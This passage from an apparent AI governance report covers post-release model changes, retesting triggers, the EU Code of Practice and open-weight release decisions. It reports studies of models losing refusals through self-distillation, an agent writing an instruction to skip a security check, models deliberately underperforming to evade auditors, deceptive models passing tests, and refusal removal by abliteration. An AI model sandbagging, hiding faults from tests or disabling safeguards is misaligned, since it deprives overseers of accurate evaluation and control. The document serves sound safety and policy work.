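Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, then repeatedly trained models on the previous round's outputs. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, it grew substantially in only 12. When they trained models to prefer some answers over others, traits grew reliably if each round continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not if each round restarted. Growth often came with less coherent writing, which would make the problem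 easier to notice.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a love of owls through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the original model trained on number sequences that its predecessor generated. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Without the default instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. Adding that shift to an untouched model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers based on how many usable sequences they produced.

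Safety deteriorated much faster when the weights carried over from one round to the next. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer a prompt with a short cue added, such as "Excellent", then trained it to answer the same way without the cue. Each updated model generated the answers for the next round. The main experiments used only 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The table shows the share of 440 other harmful requests that the models fulfilled.

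| Training | Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | Qwen3 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts, with the cue "Excellent" | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful prompts, with friendly feedback from a simulated user | Not tested | up to 64% |
| Specially selected harmless prompts, with the cue "Excellent" | 70% | 83% |

The cue "Do not help with my request" did not make the models less safe, so repetition alone was not the cause. The changes were mostly in the first few words of the answers, which suggests that each round enlarged a slight shift away from refusing. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that much of a model's safety training affects only the opening words of its answers.

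The results are close to a worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the stage of training at which harmfulness was highest, and randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. A developer that repeated its refusal test between rounds would also notice a model that fulfilled 94% of harmful requests.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found less extreme losses in models from three families as they improved themselves over 500 steps. Refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

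Faults can also persist in a system's instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Corrupted test tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. In this case, a reviewer could have found the fault by reading the instructions.

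Some of the most alarming figures are calculated rather than measured. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that losing 1% of safety per generation would add up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.40), but it assumes a constant loss that nobody corrects. In the *Circuit Anchors* experiments, refusals fell much faster than that at first and then levelled off. Gong and colleagues also caution that many studies cited as evidence of growing risk do not show risk building up over successive updates, and they recommend checking for this by scoring every saved version with the same fixed tests.

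### Whether repeated testing favours hidden faults

Suppose a developer tests every new model, retrains any that fail and builds the next generation from one that passes. This process will remove the faults that the tests detect, but later generations can inherit any that they miss. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call a general form of this idea the alignment drift hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect measures.

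A simple model shows how hidden faults could build up. Let f be the chance that a newly trained candidate acquires a serious fault, and c the chance that the tests catch it. If the developer retrains until a candidate passes, the chance that the chosen model has a new hidden fault is

q = f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

If f is 5% and c is 90%, q is about 0.5%, so testing makes each generation much safer. But if hidden faults never disappear, the chance of having at least one after n generations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or about 10% after 20 generations.

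This calculation assumes that serious hidden faults keep appearing, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but a standard test can detect that. When Clymer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on neutral instructions, its willingness to break the law to gain power or protect itself changed little. GPT-4o-mini became more willing and then less so. The researchers also point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training to be harmless or honest, still reasoned in a mostly benign way.

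Hidden faults must also survive from one generation to the next. Vo and colleagues found that a trait can last ten generations, though it weakened. They did not test whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. Trying to correct a fault can hide it instead, as some repairs for emergent misalignment did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that 10,000 examples of good behaviour nearly eliminated a GPT-4o model's misaligned answers in a standard test, but that instructions resembling its insecure-code training still produced them on two of eight questions.

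The calculation also holds the tests fixed. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value. When 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive group, about 32% of those left after repeated selection were deceptive, meaning they scored well but did harm. This result depends heavily on the setup, in which the deceptive group scored as well on average as the good one, while neutral beliefs scored worse and died out. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined better evaluators, changing tests and random changes in beliefs. The study used no real models, so the percentages are not forecasts.

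Hiding a fault may also make a model less capable. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, alignment collapsed when a model could fool the detector without losing capability, but not when fooling it reduced capability. In another, selection removed the systems that drifted quickly, so the survivors drifted more and more slowly. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably either wrong or too slow to matter in practice, though they think it could apply better to more powerful systems.

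### Held-out tests and independent audits

Even developers who rely on repeated testing accept that repetition can make the tests less reliable. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing a model in many ways, finding the cause of any warning sign, going back to an earlier stage of training and trying again. It acknowledges that each repetition puts some selection pressure on the tests. It suggests, as a judgement rather than a measured result, that a developer with many excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while a handful of repetitions could be too many for a developer with only two or three checks.

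Checks protect better in combination when they have different weaknesses. If each check misses 30% of serious faults and the misses are unrelated, two checks together miss 9% and six miss 0.07%. Real checks tend to share weaknesses. For example, a model that conceals its aims in conversation may pass every test that relies on conversation. Six sets of questions therefore protect less than a combination of questions, examination of the model's internal activity and monitoring after release.

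A held-out test, which the developer never uses in training, gives a cleaner measurement, but it needs replacing once its results have influenced the model. An outside body could keep several test sets in reserve and retire each one after its results lead the developer to retrain the model.

Independent auditors can look for faults that the developer's tests were not designed to find. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a trial in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In another study, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Auditors therefore need access to the weights and preferably to the training data.

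Trials with planted faults also give a rough estimate of c, the chance that the tests catch a serious fault. Anthropic recommends that a red team with knowledge of all the checks build a misaligned model to evade them. If the model passes, the checks need improvement. Catching it gives only limited reassurance, because an accidental fault may be very different from those the red team thought of.

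## Deciding which changes require a new assessment

Held-out tests and independent audits can take weeks, while a hosted model may change several times a month. A developer therefore needs rules for deciding which revisions it can release based on existing results. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance by the developer, that requires a new assessment when it occurs. Setting it in advance matters because the people who judge whether a change is minor often also want to release it.

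### Five kinds of trigger

A time trigger requires a new assessment at fixed intervals. Outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to the schedule, and each assessment will reflect changes that the developer did not make, such as better public scaffolds. But a schedule can miss short-lived problems. Grok's obsolete instructions were live for 16 hours, and OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o three days after finishing its release. A test every six months would probably have missed both.

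A compute trigger requires a new assessment when further training uses more than a set amount of compute. Developers can plan for it easily because they know roughly how much compute a training run will use. However, many important revisions use very little. Abliteration, new tools and new instructions need no training, and the later improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically needed less than 1% of the original training compute.

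A capability trigger applies when a model's score on dangerous tasks passes a set level. The score is a better guide to possible harm than compute, but the developer has to test the model to get it, and weak elicitation will delay the trigger. Capability triggers also miss changes in propensity, such as the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

An access trigger applies when the developer gives a model new tools, opens it to new users, allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights. The developer has to decide on each of these steps, so it has time to test beforehand. The trigger misses changes to the model itself, and it can miss tools that customers connect on their own servers, because the developer may not know about them.

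An incident trigger requires a new assessment after a model causes harm or nearly does. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about the incident.

The table gives an invented rule of each kind for the hosted coding assistant.

| Trigger | Rule | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
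| Time | Every six months | Faulty instructions that are live for one day |
| Compute | Further training exceeds 5% of the original compute | Fine-tuning on a bank's code |
| Capability | Success on test attacks rises by 5 points | Weaker refusals with the same hacking skill |
| Access | Any new tool, type of user or fine-tuning option | A patch that removes a safety reminder |
| Incident | Any confirmed attack that used the assistant | An attack with stolen weights that nobody traces |

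Each rule catches some changes that the others miss, but none would reliably catch the patch that removes a safety reminder. To catch it, the developer needs to run at least a short refusal test after every edit to the instructions. As with a model that keeps learning, the developer should compare the results with those of the last fully assessed version, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

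### Using cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones

Suppose the developer makes 40 revisions a year, of which 4 have a serious effect on safety. It runs a short automated test after each revision and a full assessment only if the short test raises an alarm. If the short test catches 90% of the serious changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the expected number of full assessments is

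0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 a year

instead of 40. The short test will also miss 0.4 serious changes a year, or one every two and a half years. Adding a full assessment every six months would give the developer another chance to find a missed change before it had been in use for long.

The 90% figure can only apply to faults that the short test measures. None of the tests that OpenAI required for the GPT-4o release measured sycophancy, so running them more often would not have helped. A short test should therefore include a few questions on each of many kinds of behaviour, even though this makes it less sensitive to small changes in any one of them.

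### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The most detailed public rules on reassessment come from the European Union. Its AI Act places duties on "providers", companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil these duties.

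Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In September 2026 the page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI were not on the list, so the Code's rules on reassessment do not bind several major developers of open-weight models. The AI Act still applies to any of them that sell or release models in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that it can impose fines for breaches of the Act's duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

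In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter.

Like the invented scheme above, the Code combines light tests with full assessments. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used per answer or the tools available to the model. The signatory chooses these points and must justify them in its safety framework. It must also carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

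Several other measures deal with changes after the assessment:

- Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and people getting round safeguards. The Code does not give a size for the margin, so a signatory needs its own method, such as one based on time horizons.
- Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to state which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case for the model's safety.
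- Measure 7.3 requires an outline of how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capability and propensity.
- Measure 7.6 sets the rules for updating the safety report that the signatory gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under Measure 7.2, a developer must reassess a model if any assumption behind the decision to release it stops being true. For the coding assistant, the developer might write that its case for release depends on the output filter staying on, customers fine-tuning only through the developer's own service, and test attacks succeeding less than 35% of the time.

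Measure 7.6 covers most of the revisions discussed so far. It lists further post-training, additional tools and more computing per answer as examples of changes that can require an update. A serious incident or near miss can also require one, even if it involved another company's similar model. If the signatory makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it has to finish the full assessment before releasing the change. If a development outside its control, such as a new jailbreak, requires the update, it only has to finish the assessment "within a reasonable amount of time".

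For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe". These exceptions partly address the complaint that fixed deadlines divert safety staff into writing redundant documents. But the six-month schedule stops applying to an older model once the company has more capable ones, even if millions of people still use it and better scaffolds keep appearing.

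The Code's greatest weakness is its reliance on the word "materially". If the share of harmful requests that the coding assistant fulfils rises from 1% to 3%, one developer may call the change material and another may not. A signatory could make its judgement easier to check by setting numerical thresholds in its framework, such as a rise of 2 percentage points in refusal failures or 5 percentage points in successful test attacks. The AI Office could then compare the signatory's decisions with those thresholds.

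The Code is also limited to systemic risks. It names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health. A change like GPT-4o's sycophancy would therefore require an update only if the developer had recognised it as a systemic risk.

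### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a signatory do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains versions of Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The company can put most of its effort into Opus, the most capable, if it can show that Opus is safe and it applies similar safeguards to the other two.

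The new model has to meet three conditions for each risk. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, except for a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the two models, such as in propensities or safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

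Without some allowance for error, almost no equally capable model would qualify. If two models are equally capable and the signatory compares them on ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one scores no higher on any of them is about 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,000. But a generous allowance could let a slightly more dangerous model pass.

Lower capability also does not guarantee better conduct. Li and colleagues compared two Qwen3.6 models, and the smaller one behaved worse. The condition about known differences should exclude such a model, but only if the developer has tested its conduct and found the difference. The Code requires a wider safety margin where information is missing, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Running the same conduct tests on both models would be a better solution.

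In most cases, the reference model must have been through a full assessment. This prevents a developer from exempting one model after another until the latest is very different from any it has properly tested. As an exception, models released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment if the signatory knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The exception is of little use for frontier models in late 2026, which are far more capable than those older models, but it could still help a company release a small model.

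### The compute test for modified models

The Code applies to the company that first develops a model, but other companies make many of the revisions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when such a company, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider itself. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

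A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares this threshold with some ways of modifying the model.

| Modification | Training compute | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
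| Removing refusals by abliteration | None | No training to count |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 17,000 times |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their longest attacks on models with filtered training data. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals and train it on a dangerous subject while staying far below the threshold.

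If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens would still take only about 1/69,000 of the compute needed to reach the lower threshold.

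Compute is only an indicator of a significant change, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that other evidence could also establish one. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Orrick adds that the guidelines do not say whether the compute used in repeated modifications is added together. If a company runs three rounds of training that each use 15% of the original compute, it is unclear whether the total of 45% makes it a provider.

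The Commission chose a high threshold so that most companies can build on existing models without taking on the full duties of a provider. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify models rather than develop their own, and should not be "unduly burdened" for making a small change. That is a good reason not to require legal documentation from everyone who fine-tunes a chatbot on customer emails. Regulators also could not check all that documentation, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million models.

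But the threshold measures how much computation went into a modification, not how much the modification changed the model's behaviour. Crossing it would not necessarily lead to a safety test. The 8-billion-weight model was trained with far fewer than the 10²⁵ floating-point operations above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Anyone who modified it enough to become a provider would therefore normally have only documentation and copyright duties, and only for the modification. Lowering the threshold would create more paperwork for such models without requiring anyone to test whether they still refuse harmful requests.

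For the most advanced models, the Code partly fills this gap by making the original provider responsible for what others may do with the model. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards. An original provider that publishes weights should therefore assess likely derivatives before release. For less advanced models, a more useful rule might require companies that host derivatives for many users to run a short refusal test and publish the result. Hosts already have the computing power to run the test, and there are far fewer hosts than people who fine-tune.

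The one-third test does not apply to a company that modifies its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat such changes, however large, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer keeps its existing duties even if it calls an update a new model. Measure 7.6, which is worded less precisely than the one-third test, determines whether the update needs a new assessment.

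### How companies' retesting rules have changed

Early company policies used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a new assessment. Anthropic's 2023 policy required one after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power. In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test after each sixfold increase or every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

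These rules were hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were still improving their elicitation. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. It had also promised a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute, but found that it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods. The company noticed both problems because its policy contained figures it could check itself against.

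Newer policies rely more on judgement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months covering all the company's publicly available models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The requirement for public releases depends on capability, so a successor that was equally capable but behaved worse would not trigger it. Such a change might still come to light in the system card that Anthropic publishes with new models, which describes the model and its test results.

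OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, summarises how the company follows the EU Code. OpenAI reassesses a model if something, such as further post-training, riskier integrations or a serious incident, materially undermines its case for the model's safety. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

This summary is weaker than the Code in two places. The Code says signatories "will" run lighter tests continuously at suitable trigger points, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them. One of the Code's three grounds for skipping a six-monthly update is that capabilities, propensities and tools are all unchanged. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed, so a model that had become more sycophantic or deceptive but no more capable might not get a new report. OpenAI's full framework, which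 it gives to the AI Office, may be stricter.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Here too, a version that behaves worse without performing better does not clearly require one.

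| Developer | Early rule | Regular schedule in newer policy | Other triggers in newer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute or three months | Risk report every 3–6 months | Significantly more capable public model; significantly riskier internal model |
| OpenAI | More than double the effective compute | Decision every six months on updating reports | Material change in capability; riskier integration; serious incident |
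| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute or three months | No fixed interval | New capability or material gain in performance |

Moving away from compute was sensible, since so many important revisions use little of it. However, outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a company has broken its own rule, because whether a model is "significantly" more capable is easier to dispute than whether an assessment was three days late. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept some regular dates, which at least limit how long a mistaken judgement can last. All three companies have signed the EU Code, so they must consider changes in propensity regardless of their own policies.

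OpenAI used a capability trigger with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability levels that require stronger safeguards. After an early assessment suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company ran further tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards. The early warning gave OpenAI time to prepare them. They included new monitoring that required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

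OpenAI has since moved some checks to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. This review is an access trigger, and it can catch dangers that arise before any customer uses the model.

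### Approving planned changes in advance

Medical-device regulators have another way to deal with frequent updates. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

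The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against set pass marks and release the update;
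- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined.

A hypothetical program examines chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from more hospitals and to support a new make of X-ray machine. The protocol reserves a test set of 600 images with a collapsed lung and 1,200 without, which nobody may use for training. For the retrained program to pass, the lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 90% for sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs it finds) and at least 88% for specificity (the share of images without a collapsed lung that it correctly clears). Before the manufacturer adds a new make of machine, the program must also find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in that machine's images. According to the impact assessment, retraining could help the program find more collapsed lungs but also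 cause more false alarms, so the protocol sets a pass mark for each measure.

A year later, the retrained program finds 564 of the 600 collapsed lungs, or 94%, with an interval of 92.1% to 95.9%. It clears 1,092 of the 1,200 healthy images, or 91%, with an interval of 89.4% to 92.6%. Both results pass, so the manufacturer can release the update for the machines already supported. But on a separate set of images from the new make, the program finds only 68 of 80 collapsed lungs, or 85%. The manufacturer cannot add that machine under the plan until a later version passes. To have the program detect pneumonia as well, the manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again, because the plan does not cover that use.

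Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. "High-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Under the Act, many providers of high-risk systems carry out this assessment themselves, so advance approval may involve less outside scrutiny than an FDA review.

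General-purpose models are harder to fit into such a plan, mainly because they have no single intended use. The X-ray program has one job and two main error rates, but someone planning to retrain a chatbot would need pass marks for everything from medical advice to hacking. Training on one task can also change behaviour on another, as happened when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code. Developers cannot reliably predict which new skills a training run will produce, so they cannot describe the modification precisely. Unlike the X-ray program in ordinary use, a chatbot also faces people who deliberately search for its weaknesses, so it may pass a fixed test but fail against a new attack.

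The six-month outlines under the EU Code describe intended changes, like the first part of an FDA plan. However, they do not have to include pass marks, and the AI Office does not approve the changes in advance. Adding a protocol for each planned change would make the outlines more useful, though protocols would work best for small, well-understood revisions such as edits to instructions, compression, or fine-tuning with a fixed method and limited data.

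For example, the developer of the coding assistant could approve a year of monthly edits to its instructions in advance. The plan would allow edits that change tone, length or formatting, but not edits that remove safety reminders or add tools. Before each release, staff would run 500 regression requests and 500 new ones on both the edited version and the last fully assessed one. The edit could go ahead if, on each set, the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in the share of harmful requests fulfilled was below 2 percentage points, and if a short test of general conduct found no new problem. An edit that failed would need a full assessment or a rewrite. A successor with new weights would need a full assessment whatever its scores on the short test.

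## Combining the results into a release decision

A plan agreed in advance can settle small revisions, but releasing a new model calls for a judgement on all the evidence. By then the developer may have a refusal rate, a range of results from fine-tuned copies, a harmfulness score after tampering, and a capability estimate with a safety margin. Adding these numbers together would make no sense, because they measure different things. An assessor can still put them in order, because a model adds to serious misuse only if four things are true:

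1. The person can get hold of some version of the model. The list of revisions and the estimates of use bear on this.
2. That version complies. Refusal, fine-tuning and tampering tests measure this.
3. Its help is good enough to matter, which is a question for the capability tests.
4. The person could not easily have got the same help elsewhere.

Strong evidence against any one of these can be enough to justify a release, at least for that kind of harm. With open weights, the first two offer little protection against a determined person, because anyone can download the model and attackers got harmful answers from all 21 models in TamperBench. The decision then depends mostly on capability and on what is already available, as it did when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

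### A worked average

Everyday harms depend more on how often the model goes wrong across all its versions. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights and has estimated where harmful requests will go. The figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Share of harmful requests | Requests that succeed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70% | 2% | 1.40 points |
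| Ordinary fine-tunes | 20% | 10% | 2.00 points |
| Model in a new scaffold | 8% | 4% | 0.32 points |
| Tampered copies | 2% | 80% | 1.60 points |
| All versions | 100% | | 5.32 points |

The average success rate is 5.3%, compared with 2% for the snapshot. Tampered copies receive 2% of the requests but account for about 30% of the successes. Ordinary fine-tunes account for more, at 38%. Halving the success rate for ordinary fine-tunes would lower the average by 1 percentage point, whereas cutting the rate for tampered copies from 80% to 60% would lower it by 0.4 percentage points.

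The success rates come from tests, but the shares are largely guesses. The next table changes the share that goes to tampered copies and adjusts the other shares in proportion.

| Share going to tampered copies | Average success rate | Part of the average due to tampered copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.2% | 10% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 30% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 53% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 70% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 84% |

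The higher shares are quite plausible, because people who want harmful help look for a version that gives it. If tampered copies account for 2% of all use, but their users are ten times as likely as other people to make a harmful request, their share of harmful requests is

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

and the average rises to 16.7%. An assessor who took the 2% straight from download figures would be wrong by a factor of three.

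Working backwards from the decision often helps. If the developer will accept an average of up to 8%, the release passes as long as tampered copies receive less than about 5.5% of harmful requests. The assessor then only has to judge whether the true share is above or below 5.5%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. In this example the evidence isn't good enough to tell, so the developer cannot use the average to justify the release.

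The share of harmful requests that go to tampered copies affects the average much more than the other shares do. Moving one percentage point of harmful requests from the unchanged model to tampered copies raises the average by 0.78 points, compared with 0.08 points for moving it to ordinary fine-tunes.

An average also doesn't show how many versions fail. If a model has 50 derivatives and each has an independent 10% chance of failing a safety test, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. To keep that chance to 5%, each derivative's chance of failing would have to be about 0.1%. Real derivatives share a parent, so their failures tend to be correlated, which makes it more likely that none fails but also that many fail at once. Even so, hardly any popular open-weight model could meet a standard that no derivative will ever fail. A developer has to consider how bad the failures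 would be and how many people would use the versions that fail.

### When to use the average and when to use the worst case

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected amount of harm, which depends on how likely a harmful outcome is and how severe it would be. The best number to base the decision on can change with severity. Suppose the model receives a million harmful requests a year and fulfils 5.3% of them, or 53,000. If each leads to a loss of $20, the total is about $1 million, and it doubles or halves if the average does.

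Suppose that one fulfilled request in a million leads to a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss is then $530 million a year. If the probability is one in ten million, the expected loss is $53 million a year. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart with today's evidence, so the calculation is almost no help to the developer. For harms like this, it is better to use a worst-case test, which measures whether anyone could cause the disaster with the model's help.

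Reversibility affects how long a mistake lasts. A fault that causes 100 harmful incidents a day will cause 300 if the host withdraws the model after three days, but 73,000 if copies stay in use for two years. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's 2025 releases. The company could restore the earlier GPT-4o after the sycophantic update, but it could not have recalled the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

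| | The developer can withdraw the model | The developer cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Each success does limited harm | Use the average and keep monitoring | Use the average over the whole life of the copies, with cautious estimates of the shares |
| One success could be disastrous | Use the worst case for customers, and for anyone who might steal the weights | Use the worst case for well-resourced actors, with a margin for later improvements |

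A disastrous harm does not belong in the top row just because the model can be withdrawn, since the first successful attempt to cause it may come before anyone notices a problem. Most models need both measures. For the hosted coding assistant, evaluators could use the average for insecure code and the worst case for attacks on power grids.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that turns these considerations into a procedure for the most advanced open-weight models. Its danger threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

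It differs from rules for hosted models mainly in that open weights cross a threshold at a lower level of capability. A developer can use gatekeeping and monitoring to reduce some of the risk from a hosted model, but can use neither once the weights are public. Two models with the same hacking skill can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one is hosted and the other is open. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a formula, so a developer has to work out how much lower the threshold should be.

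One possible method sets the release limit below the danger threshold, leaving room for the growth that comes from improving existing weights. In the earlier example, retesting an old model showed its time horizon growing by a factor of 1.75 a year, and a horizon of 40 hours counted as dangerous. A hosted model due for reassessment in six months could be released with a horizon of up to 30 hours. If people will use copies of an open-weight model for two years, its horizon could grow by a factor of 1.75², or about 3.1, so the limit falls to 13 hours. The loss of filters and monitoring would justify lowering that limit further, because the calculation covers only later improvements.

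After the tests, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
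| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend the release |

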